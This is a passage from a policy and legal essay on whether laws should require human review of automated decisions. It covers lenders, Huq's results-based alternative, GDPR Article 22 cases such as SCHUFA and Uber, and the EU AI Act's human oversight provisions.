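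The preference for fast partners gives companies a second reason to drop human review, beyond the wages saved in the lenders' game. Suppose six companies must agree in turn before a shipment can move. If each takes ten seconds, the deal takes a minute. If one of them takes ten minutes because a person has to approve, the deal takes nearly eleven minutes, and the other five have a reason to replace that company even if its prices are the lowest. A mandate that covered all six would remove the problem only until they found a company abroad that it didn't cover.

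A story is not evidence, and Critch and Russell still see a role for law. They cite American food and drug regulation as a precedent and think algorithms will eventually need something similar. But they warn that unless more places adopt laws like the GDPR, such laws may only determine where harmful algorithms run.

### How much a mandate costs a country

The weakest step in this argument is the last one, that countries without mandates become the most powerful, because it depends on how much a mandate slows an economy down. If two economies start at the same size and review cuts one's annual growth from 5% to 3%, the other will be nearly twice as large after 35 years. If review cuts growth from 3.1% to 3%, the gap will be about 3.5%, which would hardly change the balance of power. Reviewing a $20,000 car loan costs perhaps $5, so a mandate limited to important decisions about individuals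 would probably have an effect closer to the smaller one. A rule that a person must approve every business deal, or every military one, could slow growth as much as in the first example.

A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether competition is as irresistible as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Governments can regulate companies, only a few states lead in AI, and those states face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. With the payoffs from the lenders' game, two states each earn 10 a year while both keep review. If one drops it, that state earns 13 for a year, until the other drops review too, and from then on both earn 8. The first state gains 3 once and loses 2 every year afterwards, which is a bad bargain unless it values each year's earnings at less than 60% of the previous year's.

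However, this calculation assumes each state can see what the other is doing and a year's lead doesn't last. If one year without review puts a state permanently ahead, the other can no longer punish it, and the result is the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. The point about small numbers also applies better to states and AI developers than to the thousands of lenders, hospitals and employers that a review mandate would bind.

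### Costly rules that have lasted

Some expensive rules about people and machines have held up under pressure from industry. Large airliners in Europe must have two pilots. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during long stretches of cruise while the other flies with the help of automation. The agency began studying the idea in 2021, and its project page lists the industry's needs among the reasons. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency did not recommend the change because it could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with present cockpits, one pilot is as safe as two.

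Like the train crew rule, this minimum could be lowered as technology improves, though the agency expects to need new cockpits and more research before it reconsiders. Aviation is also an unusually favourable case for a mandate, because passengers care a great deal about crashes and an inspector can check that two people are in the cockpit. Where firms can easily comply with a rule without meaningful review, its survival is much weaker evidence that it works. A lender whose reviewers spend twenty seconds on each file has little reason to lobby against its mandate or move abroad, so some of the longest-lasting mandates may have no effect.

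A stopgap can still be worth having. The forum post argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. How much time depends partly on how quickly organisations change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's large economic effects will take decades, with people and organisations mostly in control and a growing share of human work devoted to controlling AI. Rapid progress in the models doesn't by itself refute this forecast, because it is about how fast organisations adopt AI. If it is right, a mandate that holds for fifteen years could cover much of the transition. But the time is useful only if governments use it to develop something more durable, such as better tests of the software or agreements with other countries, and a rule that makes people feel safe gives governments less reason to do so.

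The same post also questions whether people should stay in charge. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that really served human interests might govern better. In that case the most harmful mandate would be one that nobody could empty or bypass, because it would keep the worse decision-maker in place. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that we can't count on the machines to keep serving us once nobody needs our consent. The question for the woman who wanted a car loan is narrower and easier to investigate. It is whether the software is more likely to wrongly refuse her with a reviewer or without one.

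## The case for regulating results instead of requiring review

If the aim is to spare the woman a wrongful refusal, the law could limit how often a lender wrongly refuses people and let the lender decide how many reviewers it needs, if any. Supporters would set standards for error rates, fairness between groups, speed and redress, and let a machine decide alone if it met them.

These standards would also be a legal minimum, but a nominal reviewer would not help anyone meet them. A lender would have to pay for either reviewers who catch mistakes or better software.

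### Huq's argument

The legal scholar Aziz Huq worked out much of this position in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), an article about government decisions such as who gets bail or welfare benefits. Huq points out that even automated decisions involve people, who design the software and choose its training data. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person looks at the case after the machine has classified it. Huq finds none of the reasons for wanting this good enough.

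One reason to require human review is that a person can catch mistakes. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the error came out only because one conscientious person looked into it. But as Huq points out, people whom the software correctly refused can appeal too, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from people who were wrongly flagged, as Taylor was.

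Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of those 100 appeal, and so do 150 of the 900 it refused correctly. If reviewers grant 80% of the deserving appeals and 30% of the undeserving ones, they correct 40 errors and make 45 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 105. If they grant only 10% of the undeserving appeals, they make 15 new errors, and the total falls to 75.

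So the argument depends on how good the reviewers are. Huq thinks they usually make things worse, and cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding risk scores. But those officers were second-guessing a forecast rather than checking a flawed record like Taylor's.

Appeals also favour people with time and money. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams and used data to estimate grades for 175,000 students. In a later essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* (Psyche, 2021), Huq argues that a right to appeal such grades would mostly help wealthier families, including some whose children deserved their low marks. Correcting the formula would help every student, including those who never complained.

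Huq is equally unpersuaded that a government owes people reasons. He argues that police officers often stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court often declines to hear cases, without explaining why, while software at least applies reasons that its designers settled in advance. This is the weakest part of the article, because officials' frequent failure to explain themselves is a poor argument against asking them to do so.

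Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The software must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet common industry standards of performance. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, which is that predicted risks match actual rates. For example, 10% of the borrowers with a predicted 10% risk of default do default. Huq leaves the details of due process, privacy and equality for later work.

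An industry standard is a weak test if the whole industry's software is poor. The later essay proposes a stricter one, in which an auditor or ombudsman would make designers justify their choices against the best available technology and would check whether the errors fall mainly on vulnerable people.

### The cost of insisting on people

EU law mostly assumes the opposite. Schwemer and Koivisto, writing on Verfassungsblog, find a "naïve" belief in human exceptionalism behind the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Lawmakers see machines as unpredictable and trust people, whose flaws are at least familiar. Schwemer and Koivisto warn that this belief can entrench bad practices merely because they are human, and lead lawmakers to overlook improvements from well-designed automation. They suggest error rates as one possible benchmark for human involvement, but don't say that a machine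 that meets it should decide alone.

Huq gives an example of the harm this trust can do. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer of them.

A rule that requires human review also does harm when qualified reviewers are scarce or slow. In Rwanda, researchers used software to screen 827 people with diabetes for eye damage, and it flagged 275 for referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of such studies, reports that 51.5% of the referred patients who got their result at once followed up the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human grader. The difference was barely statistically significant. A human grader on the spot might have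 done as well as the software, but the reason to use software is that such graders are scarce.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, found a larger effect in an American trial. Every young patient in the group given an automated exam at the clinic completed it, while 22% of those told to see an eye doctor did so. The paper's listed affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes such software and so had an interest in the result.

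The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who supports Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, notes that government agencies also keep some people waiting years for a ruling. Suppose officials take a year and wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 eligible applicants, while software takes a day and wrongly refuses 100. The software wrongly refuses 50 more people but saves the 900 it approves a year's wait. If the agency can correct its mistakes within a month, most applicants would probably choose the software.

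Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues that where AI outperforms people, the law should sometimes give people a right to demand AI and impose a duty to use it.

Companies have made a similar argument in the EU's debate over simplifying its digital laws. The GDPR lets a company automate a decision when this is "necessary" for a contract. In *Digital Omnibus*, the insurers' trade federation Insurance Europe complains that some regulators never consider automation necessary if people used to do the same job. The federation has an interest in the matter, since its members would save on staff, but it also argues that automating simple claims would get customers their money faster and free experts for complicated cases.

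A statement by Insurance Europe (2026) gives the example of a driver who sends a photo of a car and immediately gets a price and a policy, with a person available on request. This illustrates speed well, but it is an easy case because a driver who dislikes the price can go to another insurer. A driver whose claim the software rejects after a crash doesn't have that option. And a driver who pays too much may never find out, like Bygrave's contented borrower.

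### What a results regime needs

Automated eye screening is a good example of a decision that regulators can judge by its results. In the United States, the FDA has authorised a system called IDx-DR to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the system's makers tested it on 900 patients in primary-care offices. It detected 87.2% of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would find about 174 of them, miss about 26, and send about 74 people without it to a specialist unnecessarily.

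A regulator can calculate these figures only because there is a right answer to compare the system's decisions with. Specialists can examine the same eyes and, in most cases, agree on which patients have the disease.

The test must also resemble the software's actual use. The trial took place in ordinary clinics, where less experienced staff take the pictures. Even so, according to *Novel artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, such systems may not work as well on kinds of patients or in settings that were absent from their training data. A company that chose its own test cases could choose easy ones. A study of another system, EyeArt, avoided this by using 30,405 consecutive screenings from England's national programme.

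Results can get worse after approval, so someone has to keep checking them. Full autonomy makes this harder because doctors who no longer read the images can't notice the software's mistakes. A regulator could require specialists to re-read a random sample. For the lender with 5,000 applications a day, checking 1% of files at ten minutes each would take about one reviewer, compared with 105 to check them all. That reviewer could estimate the error rate but would miss most individual errors.

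Software also changes after approval. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin points to FDA guidance under which manufacturers describe in advance the changes they plan and how they will test them. Htin would also have companies report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that hospitals could learn from one another's accidents.

Finally, someone must pay for the errors, or an agency can profit from them. Michigan's unemployment agency made money from false accusations. The state's penalties for benefit fraud were so large that the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MIDAS. A fine or compensation for each wrongful accusation would have reversed that incentive.

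Htin would presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised safety standard. This would make it easier for victims to sue, but it would also excuse a developer that followed the standard and still caused harm. Insurance may work better. If monitoring costs $30,000 and an insurer charges a company $50,000 more for software without it, the company will pay for the monitoring. Htin would still require companies to give people a meaningful role.

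### Decisions with no answer to check

Suppose a housing office has one vacant flat and two applicants, a father sleeping in a car with two children and a woman whose partner beats her. Software can check whether each is eligible, because the law sets an income limit. But it can't determine who needs the flat more in the way it can detect eye disease. Nothing that happens later will show whether the office chose correctly, so an error rate for the decision has no meaning.

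A developer could instead predict something measurable, such as which applicant is more likely to be in hospital within a year. The regulator could then test the prediction, but the office would be answering a different question. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make this objection to automated decisions generally. They argue that relying on what can be counted changes the nature of a decision, and that decisions about people involve moral considerations algorithms may never be able to handle.

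Huq largely agrees. The article rules out machine decisions with an ethical component and those where officials have no good measure of what they want to predict. Critics have raised the second objection to software that rates teachers. These exceptions cover much of what courts and welfare offices do. Lobel is less cautious and, in a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), lists criminal justice and child welfare among the areas where AI might improve decisions.

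Car loans fall somewhere in between, because lenders can measure repayment only among the people they accept. A regulator could require lenders to accept a small random share of the people their software refuses and see how many repay. The lenders would lose money on some of these loans, and the results would take years. Without a test like this, a limit on wrongful refusals would be very hard to enforce.

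### Hearings, averages and brakes

Even where results can be measured, some people want a hearing however accurate the software is. Huq replies that a human decision can be humiliating, especially for someone on welfare whom an overworked official judges in a few minutes, and suspects that our children will find machine decisions normal. Coglianese adds that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. These are good reasons not to assume that everyone wants a human decision, but they don't justify denying one to people who do. An agency could offer a hearing on request and still judge its software by results.

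A good average can also hide bad treatment. A lender that gets 2% of its decisions wrong makes 100 mistakes a day on 5,000 applications. If one group makes up a tenth of the applicants, the software could be wrong about 11% of them and 1% of everyone else, and the average would still be 2%. The regulator can set a limit for each group, but Huq notes that the common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once, so someone has to make a moral decision about which measure matters.

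Huq argues that an error doesn't by itself prove that the victim was wronged. Criminal courts convict some innocent people even though they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and in his view the relevant question is whether the system was flawed. That may be right in general, but it is little comfort to Catherine Taylor, who needed somewhere to live. A results regime could do better by guaranteeing compensation and quick correction of factual errors. But someone would have to investigate her complaint, so this guarantee would probably bring back some human review.

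The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that regulating results does nothing to slow the transfer of decisions to machines. Each system that passes its test can replace more people, and more systems will pass as the technology improves. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes American human-in-the-loop laws as a hard-won victory against pressure for total automation. In Europe, the digital rights group EDRi (2026) warned that the proposed changes to Article 22 could make automation the default in employment, credit and access to services.

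Huq accepts that requiring human involvement can act as a brake, and thinks this might justify it for lethal drone strikes, where making decisions easier could mean more killing. For most decisions, though, Huq doubts that scattered individuals can use a right to human review to limit the power of governments and large companies, and would rather break up that power directly. Supporters of regulating results can also argue that if people get better treatment from software, slowing its spread harms them. An essay in Noema that argues for a right to freedom from automation concedes that automation can improve routine services such as renewing a driving licence.

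But this reply assumes that a regulator can still withdraw software that stops meeting the standard. If a lender has dismissed its underwriters and a regulator suspends its software, nobody is left to decide on loans, so the regulator will be under great pressure to let the software keep running. A law that regulates results would therefore have to make firms keep enough trained people to take over, an expense that competition would otherwise lead them to cut.

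## GDPR Article 22: when a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR has bound lenders, employers and platforms across the EU since May 2018, so it comes closer than most review mandates to a uniform legal minimum. It bans some decisions in which no person takes part and allows others if people can ask for a review afterwards, but it doesn't require companies to review decisions before they take effect.

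### What the article bans and allows

Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them "similarly significantly". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that the article applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effect must be legal or similarly significant.

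A refused car loan easily meets the condition about effects, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Legal effects include losing a contract or a social benefit (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). It is less clear whether smaller decisions meet the condition. In 2021 an Amsterdam court held that drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber were not significantly affected when software chose which of them to offer a ride, as the law firm De Clercq reports in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. Two years later the appeal court disagreed. One ride matters little to a driver, but the same software allocates all of them, so the effects can add up.

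The 1995 directive created only a right, but the CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may let software take a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards, and the CJEU expects these to include the same rights. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

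These safeguards can all come after the decision. A lender that relies on the contract exception can refuse the woman's car loan at once and have a person review her file only if she asks.

Unsere Wasserkraft, an Austrian energy supplier, confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later, with no person involved. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority accepted that the automated screening was necessary for the contract, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The authority reprimanded the supplier only for telling customers too little.

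Much depends on what "necessary" means. Hardly any contract strictly needs software to decide, since banks lent money for centuries without it, but an online shop can't keep every customer waiting at the checkout for a clerk. *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (Westphal, 2025) reports an Austrian case in which a consumer association sued a mail-order company whose software decides who may pay by invoice or in instalments. According to CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules*, the Austrian court has asked the CJEU whether refusing these options is significant when the customer can still pay by card, and whether automation is necessary if the company could offer manual review.

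If courts interpret Article 22 strictly, it would come close to requiring human review before a decision takes effect, while under a looser interpretation review would normally happen on request. Legislators may settle the question before the courts do, since the European Commission has proposed rewriting the article. Britain has already replaced its own version.

### How a reviewer takes a decision outside the article

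The contract exception leaves the woman with some rights, but she may have none of them if an employee reviews the software's output before the lender refuses her, because the decision is then no longer based "solely" on automated processing.

Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 confirm this. Under the Dutch text quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the decision chain. On that reading, adding an employee to the chain seems to be the ordinary way to comply.

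The lender with 5,000 applications a day therefore has three options:

| What the lender does | Reviewers | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every file for ten minutes | 105 | The article doesn't apply |
| Lets software decide and reviews complaints | 2 | Unlawful unless an exception applies, and applicants can demand a person and contest the result |
| Approves every file in twenty seconds | 4 | The article should apply if the review is nominal, but the lender will say that it doesn't |

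The 20-second approval costs the lender only two more salaries than review on request. It also lets the lender claim that it needs no exception under Article 22 and owes applicants no further review.

The company can also claim that it owes them no explanation of the software. A company that takes solely automated decisions must disclose that it does so and give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the CJEU held, in case C-203/22, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo reports that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or a court. The woman whose file gets twenty seconds of attention may lose these rights, although the GDPR's general rules, such as the duty to keep her data accurate, still protect her.

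The guidelines are meant to close the gap by excluding "a token review". Metikoš (2023) explains the test in more detail in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Under it, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and the involvement must be more than symbolic. Bygrave had argued for much the same reading of the 1995 directive.

This deals with the worst cases but leaves many doubtful ones. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each file, has the power to overrule the software and does so once in 200 cases. It is hard to say whether that review is nominal, yet the answer determines whether the applicant has all the rights in Article 22 or none, because the article covers only solely automated decisions.

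### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down the claimant, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

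If SCHUFA had been right, nobody would have owed OQ a full explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said that only the lender had made a decision, and lenders generally don't know how credit agencies calculate their scores. The CJEU saw a risk that companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work in this way. In December 2023 it held that the score itself can be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score was poor.

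The ruling makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 through nominal review by its staff. Even if a loan officer opens every file and clicks "refuse", the score can still count as the decision if a low score nearly always leads to refusal. The CJEU treated the German court's finding, which is much like an override rate, as evidence of who really decides, but it set no threshold. If a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score presumably plays the "determining role" that the judgment requires. This is much less clear if the bank lends to 300 of the 1,000.

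The CJEU also didn't have to establish the figure itself, because it relied on the German court's description of what banks do (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Future claimants will have to prove how closely their own bank or landlord follows the score, even though the bank has the records.

The CJEU also didn't decide what happens when one company both scores applicants and makes the decision. Its concern about circumvention involved three parties: an agency, a bank and an applicant. A lender that builds its own scoring software and pays someone to approve the results could argue that the judgment doesn't cover it. I expect a court would reject that argument, since the applicant is in the same position either way.

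When a score counts as a decision, the agency that produces it needs one of the three exceptions, which are hard for it to meet. In the Austrian energy case, the regulator found that KSV1870, the agency that supplied the score, had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no consent. It banned the agency from calculating scores from that customer's data for automated decisions unless the customer agreed. The energy supplier was allowed to automate the rejection, even though the agency could not lawfully supply the score behind it.

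German law might still authorise SCHUFA's scores. The court that referred the case seriously doubted this, because the law regulates how businesses use a score but not how an agency produces one. The CJEU added that a national law can't authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's basic principles.

Credit agencies have an interest in having their ratings treated as "recommendations" rather than "decisions". The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the distinction as commercially significant and asks whether agencies can find legal and affordable ways to secure that treatment. An agency could, for example, make its customers promise that an employee will weigh each score against other factors. This would cost the agency little, and it would have no reason to check whether customers keep the promise.

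### Uber's fraud team in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already heard a case in which a company said it employed real reviewers. On 4 April 2023 it decided drivers' three linked cases against Uber and a rival, Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team then had to examine other facts and confirm or rule out fraud, following written protocols. The lower court had accepted this account in 2021.

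The appeal court asked for evidence, but according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber didn't explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the employees were based in Krakow, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which they had spoken to a blocked driver before making the final decision. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court), so the decisions about these three drivers counted as solely automated.

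The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

The ruling shows that a court can find human review to be nominal even when the company has named a review team and described its procedure, as Uber had. The burden of proof decided the case. The drivers couldn't have shown from outside how long anyone in Krakow spent on their files, but Uber could have produced records and didn't.

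However, a company that loses for lack of records will keep better ones next time, and it can do so without improving its reviews. A lender could add a box for "other factors considered" and have its employees tick it. The interview is a more demanding standard because the driver can at least answer the accusation. But according to BDK Advokati, the court accepted that the interview had taken place and did not assess its quality, so a five-minute scripted call might have been enough.

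The court applied Article 22 to account closures and also to the software that assigned rides, calculated prices, rated drivers and estimated the probability of fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. Drivers could therefore demand an explanation of each. But in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a penalty of €584,000.

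### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, announced a far larger fine against Uber, of €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took to the French regulator, CNIL. The AP handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

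The AP examined incidents between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation, so the fine covers both offences.

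When drivers were suspended, "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income," the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The software had accused some of them of taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and others of accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Both accusations depend on the driver's intent. A driver who left the usual route because of an accident could have quickly explained this to a reviewer.

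Uber disputes part of the findings and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations. No court has yet given a final ruling, and Sterling notes that companies often get such fines reduced or reversed after years of appeals.

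If the fine stands, it will be the second-largest under the GDPR, and much too large for a company to treat as a routine expense. The delay weakens its deterrent effect, though. A manager who discounts future costs by 10% a year would count an €825 million fine eight years away as about €385 million today, and might expect to have changed jobs by then. But the AP calculated the fine from Uber's turnover in 2025, several years after the conduct ended, so a company that grows during the investigation will pay a larger fine.

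The AP found that reviewers were missing, which is much easier to prove than that they did a bad job. If Uber had paid someone to glance at each suspension for twenty seconds, the AP would have had to judge the quality of that person's work, as the appeal court tried to do with the team in Krakow. The fine gives competitors a strong reason to hire a reviewer, but a much weaker reason to give that reviewer enough time.

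### How often anyone enforces the article

Enforcement has been rare and slow. SCHUFA, the CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, came more than five years after the GDPR took effect. OQ complained to her regulator in October 2018. The regulator rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the German court sent its questions to the CJEU in October 2021. The French drivers complained in 2020 and waited six years for the fine on Uber.

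Regulators became more active in 2025. Besides the Austrian decision on KSV1870, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 after software had rejected credit card applications without human involvement. The fine was for giving boilerplate answers to customers who asked for the reasons, and it leaves open whether the automation was lawful. In May 2025, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

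These are small numbers compared with the number of decisions. The privacy group noyb collected records from 2,440 people about another credit agency, CRIF, and datenschutz notizen reports that they contained more than 28,000 transmitted scores, or more than eleven per person. Not all of these scores will have decided anything important, and some companies may have kept careful reviewers because of Article 22. Others rely lawfully on an exception, or settle complaints before a regulator rules. So the short list of cases doesn't prove that most companies break the law, but it does mean that a company that breaks it has had little reason to expect trouble.

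Organisations supported most of the successful cases. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme represented the French drivers, a drivers' union and a data rights group supported the claims in Amsterdam, and noyb started the complaints in Austria. Uber drivers have two advantages that refused borrowers lack. They can organise, as train crews can, and they notice at once when they can't log in.

A lender that employs no reviewers now risks an enormous penalty, though it would be slow to arrive. The penalty for nominal review is still small. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't show that its review team did anything useful, but the drivers won mainly information.

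New cases may extend Article 22 to more decisions before anyone settles what counts as good review. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. In a separate Dutch action, WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets each driver's pay and allocates rides. Employees could not approve every fare and match while passengers wait. If the court agrees that these are significant decisions, Uber will have to show that automating them is necessary for its contracts with drivers, or rely on another exception.

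## What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

A lender can keep a decision from falling under GDPR Article 22 by having an employee review it first. That review doesn't remove duties under the EU AI Act, which depend on what a system is for, whether or not a person takes part in the decision. But the Act is vague about what human overseers must do. It requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, and deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them. With one narrow exception, it doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions.

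### When a hiring tool is high-risk

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an employer uses it to fill 20 trainee posts. Two thousand people apply, and recruiters read the 50 top-ranked CVs and decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Most of their duties apply only if the program is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the qualifying uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

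Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its program only gives advice and recruiters make every decision, because human involvement can't change what a system is for. The guidelines give the almost identical example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who may review or override its recommendations. The tool is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, tells companies that there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption".

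The Commission rules out making a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Even recruiters with full power to override the output don't change the classification, so a clerk without that power wouldn't either. The program would also break Article 14, which requires overseers to be able to override a high-risk system.

The Act therefore does not have the weakness that Green found in laws about "solely" automated decisions, which an agency can avoid by adding a nominal reviewer. Similarly, the Commission treats software that helps managers decide on pay or working hours as making the decision if the manager relies significantly on its output, even if the manager formally decides.

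The guidelines could still change. The Commission published them as a draft in May 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, still describes the draft as the reference text for classification decisions made before the high-risk duties apply. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

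### The exit for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take software out of the high-risk category if it does only minor work in a listed area and meets one of four conditions. The hiring examples below follow or adapt the Commission's own.

| Condition | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Schedules interviews | Labels CVs "high fit" or "low fit" |
| It improves work that a person has finished | Flags contradictions in a recruiter's report | Replaces the recruiter's conclusion with its own |
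| It detects patterns in past decisions | Looks for bias in anonymised hiring records | Evaluates the recruiters who made the decisions |
| It prepares for a later assessment | Puts CVs into a searchable database | Recommends candidates |

Software that profiles people doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will do a job. A program that ranks applicants by suitability can hardly avoid profiling them, so it is high-risk even if its maker calls the ranking preparatory.

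The third condition contains one of the Act's clearest requirements for review of an individual decision. If the software flags a past decision as inconsistent, its finding may not change that decision without "proper human review". The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review that includes what the first assessor considered. Oddly, this requirement applies to software exempt from the high-risk duties, and Article 14 contains nothing as specific for software subject to them.

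Providers decide for themselves whether their software is exempt from the duties. They must write down their reasons and register the software in a public EU database, but they don't need approval. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can later reclassify the software and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the duties. The authorities can use the database to find claims to check, though a provider acting in bad faith might not register.

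The European Commission has tried to close some obvious loopholes. A provider can't split a ranking program into small modules and exempt each one, because the combination counts as a single system. The Commission also warns that excluding hiring in the terms of service doesn't exempt a provider whose advertising promotes that use. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a ranking tool may take on the provider's duties.

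### What the provider must build

Once the ranking program is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* (an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the program, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or both. These safeguards and measures must suit the program's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

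The people who oversee the program must then be able to do five things:

1. Understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults. If the provider tested the program mostly on CVs from recent graduates, recruiters need to know that before they use it on people returning to work after ten years.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the program makes recommendations for a person to act on.
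3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that a candidate meets 80% of the criteria or that she beat 80% of the other applicants.
4. Decide in any particular case not to use the program, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to do these five things, but it doesn't specify how often they must do them. It also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers can argue that a simple tool needs little oversight.

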